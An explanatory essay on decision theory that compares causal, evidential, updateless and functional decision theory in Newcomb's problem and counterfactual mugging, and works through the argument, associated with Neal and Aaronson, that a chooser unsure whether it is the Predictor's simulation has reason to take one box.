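# Whether being simulated, or a quantum coin, changes the rational choice in Newcomb-style problems

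## The two problems and the rules for choosing

Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when unsure of the outcome. In each, a Predictor (many forum writers call it Omega) forecasts what you will do and pays you or not depending on the forecast. Decision rules that agree on nearly every everyday choice give opposite answers in these cases. The answers may change if you suspect that you are a simulation run to make the forecast, or if a coin toss in the story is a quantum event in which every outcome occurs. To tell whether they do, we first need the standard answers, and the reasons for them, when the story includes neither possibility.

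### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the first problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A being called the Predictor has often predicted your choices and those of people like you, and as far as you know it has never been wrong. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The Predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all of this except which prediction it made.

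| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states conditions that most writers leave tacit. The Predictor fills the boxes before you start deliberating and cannot change them afterwards. You have plenty of time to think. You care only about the money from this one episode, so you have no reputation to build. The Predictor is right with probability R, which is the same for people who take one box as for people who take two. R should also be your own estimate of the probability that the forecast matches your act, because nothing else you know about yourself or the Predictor's method gives you reason to change it.

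Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. You compute the expected value of each act using probabilities conditional on your performing it. If you take one box, the chance that the million is there is R; if you take both, it is 1 − R. That gives:

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The two are equal at R = 0.5005, and EDT favours one box above that. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sum you give up. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.55. Nozick supposed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal, who argues for two boxes in realistic versions of the case, thinks many people would still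 take one.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Your act cannot change what is already in the box, so you use the same credence, or degree of belief, that the million is there (call it q) for both acts. Taking one box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is $1,000 better whatever q is. This comparison does not depend on R, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether the Predictor is 51% or 99.99% reliable. Some, including Howard Sobel, defend taking both boxes even when the prediction is certain to be right.

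Both rules tell you to maximise expected utility, but they differ over which expectation to use. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates them with the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. The evidential quantity, E(U | A = a), is the average utility of the people who actually smoke. The causal quantity, E(U(a)), is the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made everyone smoke without changing their genes. Even if smoking itself is harmless, smokers can have lower average utility because more of them have the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, whatever the Predictor detected in you corresponds to the lesion. People who take one box are richer on average than people who take two, but each one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both.

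Defenders of one-boxing argue that one-boxers win more. Causal decision theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* records, that the game rewards irrationality, and that a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than signs of them. They can still accept that a person who expects to face the game does well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even if the act itself is a mistake. Philosophers remain split, but decision theorists heavily favour taking both boxes. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of the philosophers in the survey's target group favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one; among the 48 decision theorists in that group, the figures were 73% and 21%.

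### Counterfactual mugging

The second problem came forty years later. Vladimir Nesov posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. The Predictor, which never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the Predictor asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the Predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had not heard of the arrangement before now, and you will never meet the Predictor again.

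Before the toss the sum is easy. Somebody with a policy of paying loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Someone whose policy is to refuse gets $0 either way. If the Predictor is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy whenever R is above 0.505, so the forecast need only be slightly better than chance. But you have to decide after the coin has landed, when paying costs you $100 and the $10,000 belonged to an outcome that did not happen. Nesov's puzzle is that the same payment looks like a good idea before the toss and a bad one after it, though the arrangement has not changed.

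If you had known in advance, you could have committed to paying, for instance by contracting with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that anyone who can commit beforehand should do so. Nesov wrote the problem so that you can't. He also ruled out repeat play, which would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to pay now for the sake of later rounds. The only question left is whether to pay after the coin lands tails, when you have made no promise to do so.

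A causal decision theorist refuses. Handing over the money has one relevant effect, which is that you are $100 poorer.

An evidential decision theorist refuses too, because EDT conditions on everything you know as well as on the act, and you know that the coin fell tails. Given tails, the probability of receiving $10,000 is zero whether you pay or not, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The same theorist passes up a visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem because the choice is correlated with the prediction. That correlation exists here too, but by paying you learn only that the Predictor would have forecast payment, and so that heads would have brought you $10,000.

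In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, you do not know what the opaque box holds, so your act can still give you evidence about money you stand to receive. If you did know, the evidential case for taking one box would disappear. Neal observes that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely accept that you should take both boxes when both are transparent. The evidential case can also disappear when one box is opaque. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which one contestant is a philosophy graduate student. The oracle, who is right 99% of the time, has asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Taking it alone would then no longer be evidence that it holds a million dollars.

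Under both evidential and causal decision theory, whether an agent agrees to pay depends on when you ask, but the cutoff differs. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* works through the timing, assuming that the Predictor forecasts your choice by scanning you and building a copy. An evidential decision theorist will commit to paying at any time before the result of the toss is revealed, because both outcomes are still open and she takes her agreement as evidence of what the copy will do. (That correlation is part of the usual set-up, not of evidential decision theory itself.) A causal decision theorist will commit only if asked before the scan, when his commitment will cause the copy to pay. After the scan he refuses, even while the coin is still hidden. Both agents would agree in advance to something they later reject, which is called dynamic inconsistency.

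### Updateless choice

A third rule, updateless choice, removes the inconsistency. It means following the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in, even after you learn it. Wei Dai (2009) gave the first general statement of it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, five months after Nesov's post.

Dai treats the agent as a piece of code and the world as a larger program that calls that code. In counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. On tails, the world-program runs the code and deducts $100 if the code chooses to pay. On heads, it runs the Predictor's forecast of the same code and adds $10,000 if the code is forecast to pay. If the forecast is accurate, code that pays ends with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while code that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as in Nesov's calculation. It stays the same after the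 agent sees tails, because Dai's agent never sets the probability of the heads run to zero.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), describe the idea as policy selection. A policy maps observations to acts, and the agent picks the whole policy before updating on any observation, which is why the theory is called "updateless". An EDT agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | a, o), where o is what the agent has observed. An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest E(U | π), then performs the act that π assigns to o.

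Choosing whole policies was a later fix for a problem with choosing single acts without updating. Suppose an agent sees one side of a coin and can choose $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side, would have chosen a different amount. An agent that considers only its answer to the side it sees may choose $10 because it expects to choose $10 on the other side, while an agent that compares policies chooses $20 on both.

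In Newcomb's problem, the policy of taking one box has the higher expected value in advance, so updateless choice agrees with EDT. This holds without exception only if the advance calculation is evidential. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the result of a causal calculation would depend on when you make it. If the Predictor bases its forecast on your DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist would still want to commit to two boxes at every later point in life.

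With no simulation and no quantum coin in the story, the verdicts are these:

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Refuse |
| EDT | Take one box if R is above 0.5005 | Refuse |
| Updateless choice | Take one box if R is above 0.5005 | Pay |

EDT and updateless choice disagree only about counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's entry attributes the difference between the two problems to who benefits. In Newcomb's problem, the person who follows the better policy can expect to collect the benefit. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, the person who pays bears only the cost, and the whole benefit of the paying policy goes to another possible self who saw heads.

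### Sleeping Beauty and self-locating credence

Every verdict in the table assumes you know that you are a person facing a Predictor whose forecast is finished. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT are sure to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging only if the agent gives no probability to being the copy inside the forecast. An agent who is unsure whether it is the copy may know everything about what the world contains and still not know which of its inhabitants it is. A degree of belief about which inhabitant one is is called a self-locating credence.

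The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced to philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and a drug erases her memory of the first waking. All the wakings feel alike. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

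Halfing keeps the prior odds between the worlds, so Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2, and she divides the other half evenly between the two tails wakings, giving each 1/4. Thirding weights each world by how many beings in it are in your situation, counting each waking separately. Tails contains two wakings and heads one, so Beauty gives 1/3 to heads and 1/3 to each tails waking. Cooper and colleagues' general formula sets your credence that you are in a given situation to the expected number of times it occurs, divided by the expected number of all the situations you might be in. For the heads waking, that is 1/2 divided by 3/2, or 1/3. The two rules give different credences only when the possible worlds contain different numbers of beings in your position.

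The halfer argues that Beauty learns nothing on waking, because she knew all along that she would wake. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) puts this in terms of Bayes' rule. Waking has probability 1 given heads and probability 1 overall, so the probability of heads stays at one half. The thirder argues that if the experiment is repeated many times, about a third of all wakings are heads wakings. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports the thirder with an outsider, Prince Probability, who gives heads one half until he walks into a lab and finds Beauty awake, then moves to one third. The prince learns something, since he could have found her asleep. But a halfer can reply that Beauty could never have found herself asleep, so the argument doesn't settle much.

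Beauty may act the same way under different rules. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) considers a version in which she bets a fraction of her wealth at even odds each time she wakes. Her wealth grows fastest over many experiments if she bets one third of it on tails, whether she plans beforehand with a credence of 1/2 in heads or reasons at each waking with a credence of 1/3. However, a halfer who judges bets one at a time can accept a set that loses money however the coin lands, while a thirder who follows the same growth rule cannot. Self-locating credence therefore matters most to a rule such as CDT, which evaluates an act from the agent's current position and so requires probabilities for what that position might be.

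### Two separate beliefs

Believing that you may be the Predictor's simulation might change the verdicts. A sufficiently powerful Predictor could make its forecast by running a copy of you through the same choice. The copy would see the same boxes, or hear the same news that the coin fell tails. The copy's answer determines the forecast, and the real chooser receives the money. If you cannot tell which of them you are, you cannot be sure that your act comes too late to affect what the Predictor does.

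The other belief is about the coin. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. If the coin toss in counterfactual mugging is a quantum event, heads came up in another branch, where a version of you either received $10,000 or did not. Nesov ruled out this reading in a postscript, which specifies that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches.

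Both beliefs seem to make the $10,000 less hypothetical, but the simulation belief concerns who you are, while the quantum belief concerns whether the outcome you did not see is real. If the coin is deterministic and fell heads, the Predictor still needs to know what you would have done on tails, so it tells its simulated chooser that the coin fell tails. You can therefore doubt which chooser you are even if only one outcome ever occurs. If the coin is quantum and you are certain you are the real chooser who saw tails, the heads branch is as real as yours, but you are not in it and will never receive its $10,000.

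## Newcomb's problem when you may be the simulation

The standard version of Newcomb's problem has no coin toss, so only the first of the two beliefs, that you may be the Predictor's simulation, bears on it. This belief undermines the causal case for taking both boxes, which assumes that your act comes too late to affect the forecast. If you might be the simulated chooser, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to take one box.

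### Where the argument came from

The causal decision theorist David Lewis came close to this idea in 1979, long before anyone published it. He described simulation as the ideal way to predict a choice. The predictor would make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and see whether it took the thousand dollars. Neal points out that Lewis showed no sign of noticing that he might be the replica.

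Neal had seen the point by about 1986, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. He published it twenty years later as a short passage in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought of the argument independently around 2002 and posted it on his blog in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (Aaronson 2005). A blogger called "Count Iblis" also posted a version before Neal's passage appeared. A mathematics student later worked it out again in a LessWrong post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, and learned from the comments that others had already made the argument.

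Aaronson argues that predicting your choice could require knowing almost anything about you, because you can make the choice depend on anything you like. In his example, a chooser remembers a summer-camp counsellor who told him off for hiding candy bars, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. A Predictor who could foresee that could foresee almost anything else about him. Aaronson calls such a prediction "you-complete", after the term in complexity theory for a problem whose solution would let you solve every other problem in its class. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so the Predictor's simulation counts as a second copy of you. You can't find out which copy you are by pinching yourself, because the other copy does the same.

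The argument appealed to Aaronson because it let him take the million and still believe that the future does not affect the past. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013), he called it the only justification for one-boxing that made sense to him. He pictured the flesh-and-blood chooser and the simulated one as two entities "tethered together", with common interests. If you are the simulated one, your choice affects the Predictor in the ordinary causal way.

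Neal wrote in 2006 that he would have found the case for taking two boxes convincing, except that philosophers had overlooked how the Predictor manages to be right so often. The only plausible method he could see was to measure the chooser's brain in detail and simulate the thinking that follows. He used the problem to illustrate a more general mistake, that of accepting a fantastic assumption and then reasoning from premises that hold only in the ordinary world. In this case, people accept that the Predictor is almost never wrong but still assume that they are flesh and blood rather than a simulation.

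Neal also replied to one of Nozick's arguments for taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes. He argued that the friend would advise you to take both whatever they saw, and that since you know this, you should take both. Neal answered that if you are in a simulation, your friend may not be there. A friend who is there and understands the situation will tell you to take one box (presumably because the friend may be in the simulation too).

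In his 2026 paper, Neal works out the simulation argument in full but applies it only to a Predictor with near-perfect accuracy, say 99.99%. He thinks nobody could achieve that accuracy without simulating each chooser's thoughts. A Predictor who merely sorts people into categories, such as philosophy students, can be moderately accurate without simulating anyone, and in that case Neal takes both boxes.

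### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The Predictor makes its forecast by running a simulation of you facing the boxes, and puts the million in the opaque box if the simulated chooser takes one box.
2. The simulation is a conscious chooser, who deliberates as you do.
3. While you are choosing, you cannot tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one.
4. Whichever you are, you want the real chooser to be rich.

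Premises 1 to 3 give you some credence that your choice will cause the forecast, and premise 4 gives you a reason to care about that. Aaronson left premise 4 out of his original post but added it in the comments, after a reader objected that the boxes prove nothing in a simulated world, because whoever runs the simulation can decide what they contain after you choose. Aaronson replied that even if you live in such a world, your goal is still to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real one, where boxes obey the usual physical laws. The causal argument fails without this premise, because a simulated chooser who doesn't care about the real chooser has no stake in the outcome. You should then decide as though you were real, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

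One commenter on the student's post thought the argument must involve backward causation. The student answered with a timeline. The Predictor picks a person, scans her, and starts a simulation in which she is falsely told that the Predictor has already made its forecast. The simulated chooser decides, and the Predictor makes its forecast from that decision and fills the real boxes. The real person then makes her choice. Every cause in this timeline comes before its effect. The argument seems to involve backward causation only because both choosers hear the same announcement and neither knows whether it is true.

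### The four cases

You may be the real chooser or the simulated one, and the other chooser may take one box or two. That makes four cases, and Neal gives the payoff to the real chooser in each:

| | You are real; the simulated chooser took one box | You are real; the simulated chooser took both | You are simulated; the real chooser will take one box | You are simulated; the real chooser will take both |
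|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the two columns where you are real, you face the ordinary Newcomb problem, and two-boxing dominates because it is $1,000 better whatever the simulated chooser did. If you are the simulated chooser, one-boxing dominates because your choice determines whether there is a million to collect, which makes it $1,000,000 better whatever the real chooser does. Since you do not know which you are, neither act dominates overall, and a causal decision theorist can no longer use dominance to justify two-boxing.

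The real chooser gets the most, $1,001,000, when the simulated chooser takes one box and the real chooser takes both. One of Aaronson's commenters proposed to aim for this by assuming that he was the simulation and taking one box, so that the real him could take both. The real him would reason the same way, though, and also take one box. To get the extra $1,000, the two would have to choose differently, but neither can tell which one he is.

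### The causal sum

With no dominant act, a causal decision theorist has to weigh the columns. In principle this takes a credence for each of the four, and those credences can move as you deliberate, because leaning towards one box makes it more likely that the other chooser leans that way too. Neal found a way round this. The advantage of taking one box is the same in both of the "real" columns and the same in both of the "simulated" ones, so you can ignore what the other chooser does. All you need is your credence that you are the simulated chooser (call it s):

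advantage of one box = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

Neal sets s at one half. There is one chooser of each kind, and he assumes that nothing you know, including your own decision, is evidence about which you are. Halfing and thirding agree here, because the Predictor runs exactly one simulation whatever happens. This gives:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Cooper and colleagues arrive at the same figure, a $499,500 advantage for taking one box. This advantage does not depend on what you expect the other chooser to do. The student's post assumes that the other chooser is equally likely to take one box or two, which gives one box an expected value of $750,250 and both boxes $250,750. If you were sure that the other chooser would take both, the values would be $500,500 and $1,000, which differ by the same amount.

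The argument works even if your credence that you are the simulation, s, is far below one half. Taking one box is the better act as long as s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, so the break-even credence is 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1%. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, it would be 1 in 11.

Neal assumes that you know how the Predictor works, but with these prizes even a slight suspicion that it simulates people would be enough to justify taking one box. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 500 chance that it does. A halfer would split that chance equally between the real chooser and the simulated one, so the probability that you are the simulated one would be 1 in 1,000. Taking one box would then have an expected payoff $1 higher than taking both.

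As in the ordinary problem, the causal sum does not include the Predictor's accuracy, R. Accuracy matters to a causal decision theorist only indirectly, because a Predictor who is almost never wrong is more likely to run simulations.

### The evidential sum

EDT already recommends taking one box when the Predictor is reliable, so believing you may be the simulation cannot change its recommendation in that case. The belief does change the expected utility calculation, because you now have to average over whether you are the real or the simulated chooser, and R becomes the probability that both make the same choice.

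If they do the same thing, the real chooser gets $1,000,000 when both take one box and $1,000 when both take two. If they differ, the real chooser gets either $1,001,000 or nothing, depending on which of them took one box. You are equally likely to be either chooser, so a mismatch is worth $500,500 on average whichever act you perform. The expected values are:

- one box: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500
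- both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

The mismatch terms cancel, which leaves one box ahead by $999,000 × R. That is positive for any R above zero, so the old threshold of 0.5005 disappears. The table compares this advantage with the one in the ordinary problem and with the causal figure:

| R | EDT, ordinary problem | EDT, may be simulated | CDT, may be simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$1,000 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
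| 0.75 | $499,000 | $749,250 | $499,500 |
| 0.9 | $799,000 | $899,100 | $499,500 |
| 0.9999 | $998,800 | $998,900 | $499,500 |

The lower rows are the realistic ones, since Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation good enough to leave you unsure who you are but only 70% accurate. In the top row, where R = 0.5, your choice is no evidence about the other chooser's, so an evidential decision theorist counts only the effect of the act itself, and the two theories give the same answer. In the bottom row, believing you may be the simulation adds only about $100 to the evidential advantage.

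When R is near 1, the evidential figure is about twice the causal one because there are two choosers. If the real chooser takes one box, it costs her $1,000. If the simulated chooser takes one box, the real chooser gains $1,000,000. Together the two acts leave her $999,000 better off. A causal decision theorist counts only the effects of your own act. Since you are equally likely to be either chooser, the causal figure is the average of the two effects, or half the total. An evidential decision theorist also counts the other chooser's act, because yours is evidence for it. If the two choosers almost always agree, the evidential figure is nearly the whole $999,000.

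So believing you may be the simulation makes causal decision theory recommend one box instead of two, while evidential decision theory (EDT) still recommends one. Neal concludes that near-perfect prediction can't help us decide between the theories. This removes one argument for EDT, that one-boxing seems obviously right when the Predictor never errs. It doesn't answer an evidential decision theorist who would also take one box from a 90% accurate Predictor that works by categories, so Neal needs other arguments against that view.

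A defender of two-boxing could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the rules say the chooser knows the boxes are already full or empty. Neal accepts that the rules can be read this way, but he says this makes a Newcomb problem with a near-perfect Predictor impossible, because any Predictor that accurate would leave choosers unsure whether the rules apply to them.

### Two choosers, each with one choice

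Neal's version of the argument treats the real and simulated choosers as two people who will probably decide alike, though neither decision causes the other. Aaronson speaks more loosely. He wrote in 2005 that you "lead a double life" in the Predictor's head, and told a commenter that the simulated chooser is really the same person. The causal calculation doesn't require the two to be the same person. One commenter on the student's post compared the chooser to somebody who knows from family lore that she descends from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. The same commenter pointed out that people often have to act without knowing whether it is too late to influence somebody else's decision. CDT has no difficulty with such cases, such as writing to a committee that may have voted yesterday, where the letter may change the result if the committee hasn't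 voted and is wasted if it has.

Other one-boxers reject this separation. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), you choose the output of the mathematical function that your decision process computes. An accurate Predictor has a model of that function, so you have, in effect, a "twin" in the Predictor's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare you and your twin to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one gives 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so will the other, and it makes no sense to imagine them giving different answers. In the same way, choosing your function's output settles both what you do and what the Predictor forecast.

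On this theory you compare only two scenarios. With the 99% accurate Predictor in their paper, either you take one box and it is 99% likely to be full, or you take both and the opaque one is 99% likely to be empty. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, respectively. In the simulation argument, all four columns of Neal's table remain possible. Your act determines which boxes you carry away if you are real, or the forecast if you are simulated, but never both, as Cooper and colleagues stress.

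Functional decision theory therefore needs fewer assumptions about minds. If the Predictor's model of you is a set of notes on scratch paper, with no consciousness and no wish to make anyone rich, and you are certain that you are the real chooser, the simulation argument does not apply. A causal decision theorist then takes both boxes, while Yudkowsky and Soares take one.

Defenders of functional decision theory have to explain when a forecast depends on your function and when it is merely correlated with it. Neal raises the case of a Predictor who sorts people into categories and has no model of your reasoning. He argues that if the theory recommends two boxes there, it does no better than CDT in the only kind of Newcomb problem that could really happen. If it recommends one box, you must imagine that your decision also settles what earlier participants chose, which Neal finds extravagant.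 When the Predictor simulates you in full, Neal thinks the theory is superfluous, because CDT already recommends one box. The remaining case is a Predictor whose model of you is too detailed to count as sorting by category but not detailed enough to be conscious. Neal says nobody understands consciousness well enough to tell whether such a model could exist.

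## Whether prediction creates a second chooser, and what that chooser wants

Nozick does not say how the Predictor makes its forecasts. A causal decision theorist needs to know, because he has no reason to take just one box unless he might be a simulation that the Predictor is running.

### Forecasting without a copy

A Predictor could do fairly well with survey data. Groups of people differ on average in almost every trait, and Neal sees no reason why willingness to take one box should be an exception. He expects philosophy graduate students, for example, to differ from everybody else in this. Broad groups contain plenty of one-boxers and two-boxers, so the Predictor would combine several facts to get narrower groups. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether you have taken a philosophy course or are under 180 cm tall, give sixteen categories. The facts need not cause the choice. If women and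 men tend to choose differently, height could help the forecast because shorter people are more often women.

The Predictor also has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the Predictor goes with the majority in each category, it is right about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. To even these out, it predicts one box for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of both groups without copying anybody, which is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box.

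The Predictor would need some dishonesty to get the data, because people's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money. It would have to convince a sample of people that they faced a genuine Newcomb problem, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past participants and vouch for its accuracy. If the sample's choices were less predictable than it had claimed, it would claim a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeat this until the claim was true. Neal offers this scheme as an answer to philosophers who think the problem could never arise. One of them is Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, who calls even a version with a 90% accurate Predictor "science-fictional".

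The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came close to running such a game in 1992. As Neal reports, they told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier answers in the session and forecast their choice in a Newcomb problem with only about a dollar at stake. The program didn't exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, since the psychologists chose the rule using the same 40 people, but even a much weaker rule would exceed an accuracy of 0.5005.

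The philosophy graduate student on the game show did not face a real Newcomb problem, because she knew her category and could guess the forecast for it. Neal shows that you still face one if you don't know your category, which is plausible when the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. You can also face one if you know your category but have no idea how people in it tend to choose.

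Your knowledge of yourself is harder to deal with, because you might think of an unusual argument while deliberating and doubt that the Predictor allowed for it. In one of Neal's worked cases, the Predictor is right 70% of the time overall, but someone who knows she belongs to an unusual fifth of the population should put its accuracy for her at about 56%, which is still high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

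### Why the method matters to Neal and not to Ahmed

Neal defends taking both boxes from a Predictor of this kind by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their reading and much else. A Predictor there is right 80% of the time, but you don't know whether it uses church membership lists, library records, bowling scores or something else. As you reach for both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, because whatever shaped your choice probably also shaped the choices of the people in the Predictor's data. But if you knew exactly what those influences were, you would see that your choice doesn't change what is in the box, and you would take both. Neal argues that you should also take both when you don't know the influences, because you would take both whatever they turned out to be.

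He supports this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty if most would take two. You know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, and at first you think these equally likely. If you consider yourself typical, taking one box should make you 80% confident that most people do the same, so EDT recommends one box. But everybody's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the argument that one-boxers end up richer fails in this case.

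That argument does not fail in the standard problem, where the Predictor makes a separate forecast for each person and most of the millionaires are one-boxers. The impersonal case helps Neal only with readers who already agree that a forecast based on your category is no more responsive to your act than one about the whole population.

Evidentialists deny that the Predictor's method matters. Their calculation includes R, the chance that the forecast is right, but nothing about how the Predictor makes it. Ahmed keeps to this view even in his reply to a story by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the Predictor reads your choice from a gene and you can take a test to find out which variant you have. Pollock argues that you would take both boxes after either result, so you may as well take both without the test. Ahmed answers, in a passage that Neal quotes, that you face a different problem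 once you have the result, because your act is no longer a sign of what the box contains. To assume that this difference doesn't matter would "beg the question against EDT".

Neal thinks this reply has an unacceptable consequence. He returns to the smoking lesion, but supposes that the lesion makes people smoke by changing which decision rule they follow. An evidential decision theorist who enjoys smoking would abstain if she didn't know whether she had the lesion. She would pay to find out, and would then smoke whatever the answer was. Neal finds it clearly irrational to pay for information when you already know that you will do the same thing either way.

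Ahmed denies that a lesion could work like this. He argues that it would also have to cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation with cancer, so it must act on their desires, which a smoker can notice in herself before she decides. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everybody knows about the correlation and wants to smoke. If that case is possible, it is a real problem for EDT, though an evidentialist can accept the result and pay for the test. Either way, the dispute doesn't involve simulations, since someone whose Predictor relies on a filing cabinet has no reason to think that she is being simulated.

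### When accuracy calls for a copy

The Predictor can't reach 99.99% accuracy by sorting people into categories. As it adds more facts about you, down to the strengths of individual synapses, you become the only member of your category, and data about other people no longer help. Neal argues that the Predictor must then know how brains work and calculate what yours will do. Your choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or your pencil breaks halfway through a sum, so the Predictor has to simulate the room as well. In 2006 Neal argued that anyone who disagrees but takes the problem seriously should at least suggest a method that involves neither simulation nor backward causation, which Nozick had ruled out.

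One of Aaronson's readers suggested that the Predictor may need to model only a small part of your brain, since it only has to forecast which boxes you take. Aaronson repeated that the choice could depend on anything about you. Another reader objected that people have limited computing power and can't make a decision depend on just anything. Aaronson then said more carefully that the Predictor must model whatever might affect your choice. But he still concluded that while you are thinking about anything relevant to the boxes, you should be unsure whether the thoughts are yours or the Predictor's.

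A third suggestion, from a reader, was that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the Predictor could just check whether you knew and accepted it. Since people who accept it take one box, the Predictor would fill the box, and you could safely take both. Aaronson replied only with a joke, but some people's choices are easy to forecast. A Predictor that invited only philosophers who had published on the problem could predict very accurately by reading their papers.

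But people this easy to forecast can usually work out the forecast themselves. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print knows that her opaque box is empty, so she is no longer in a Newcomb problem. To be almost always right about people who can't guess its forecast, the Predictor needs to know much more about them.

That still doesn't prove that predicting your choice requires a simulation. We can sometimes prove what a computer program will output without running it, and a Predictor might find a similar shortcut for predicting your choice. Nobody has described such a shortcut or shown that it's impossible, so Neal's burden-of-proof argument supports at most a presumption that simulation is needed.

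A Predictor that is only modestly accurate may still have simulated you. Neal imagines one that simulates people very accurately but has a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. The assistant's mistakes affect all kinds of people equally, so you would have no reason to think that you in particular could beat the game.

### Whether you could be the simulation

A simulation of you, however detailed, gives you reason to doubt which chooser you are only if you could be the simulated one. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does (how it responds to inputs, leads to other states and produces behaviour) and not by what it is made of. On this view, a computer that reproduces the relevant workings of your brain consciously thinks your thoughts.

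People who reject functionalism can reply in two ways. They can deny that a computer could reproduce a person's thinking, which would leave the Predictor with categories and similar methods. Or they can accept that it could but say the simulation would be a philosophical "zombie", which functions exactly as a conscious person does but has no experiences. Since you have experiences, you would know you weren't the simulation. Neal thinks you should then treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes, though he doesn't argue for this.

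The zombie goes through the same steps as you do, including the one where you conclude that you are conscious and therefore real. It takes both boxes, the Predictor leaves the opaque one empty, and you collect $1,000. A causal decision theorist can accept that result, as he does in the ordinary problem. But he has to say that his evidence for being real is the experience itself, which the zombie lacks. The thought "I am conscious, so I must be real" can't be his evidence, because the zombie produces the same words for the same functional reasons.

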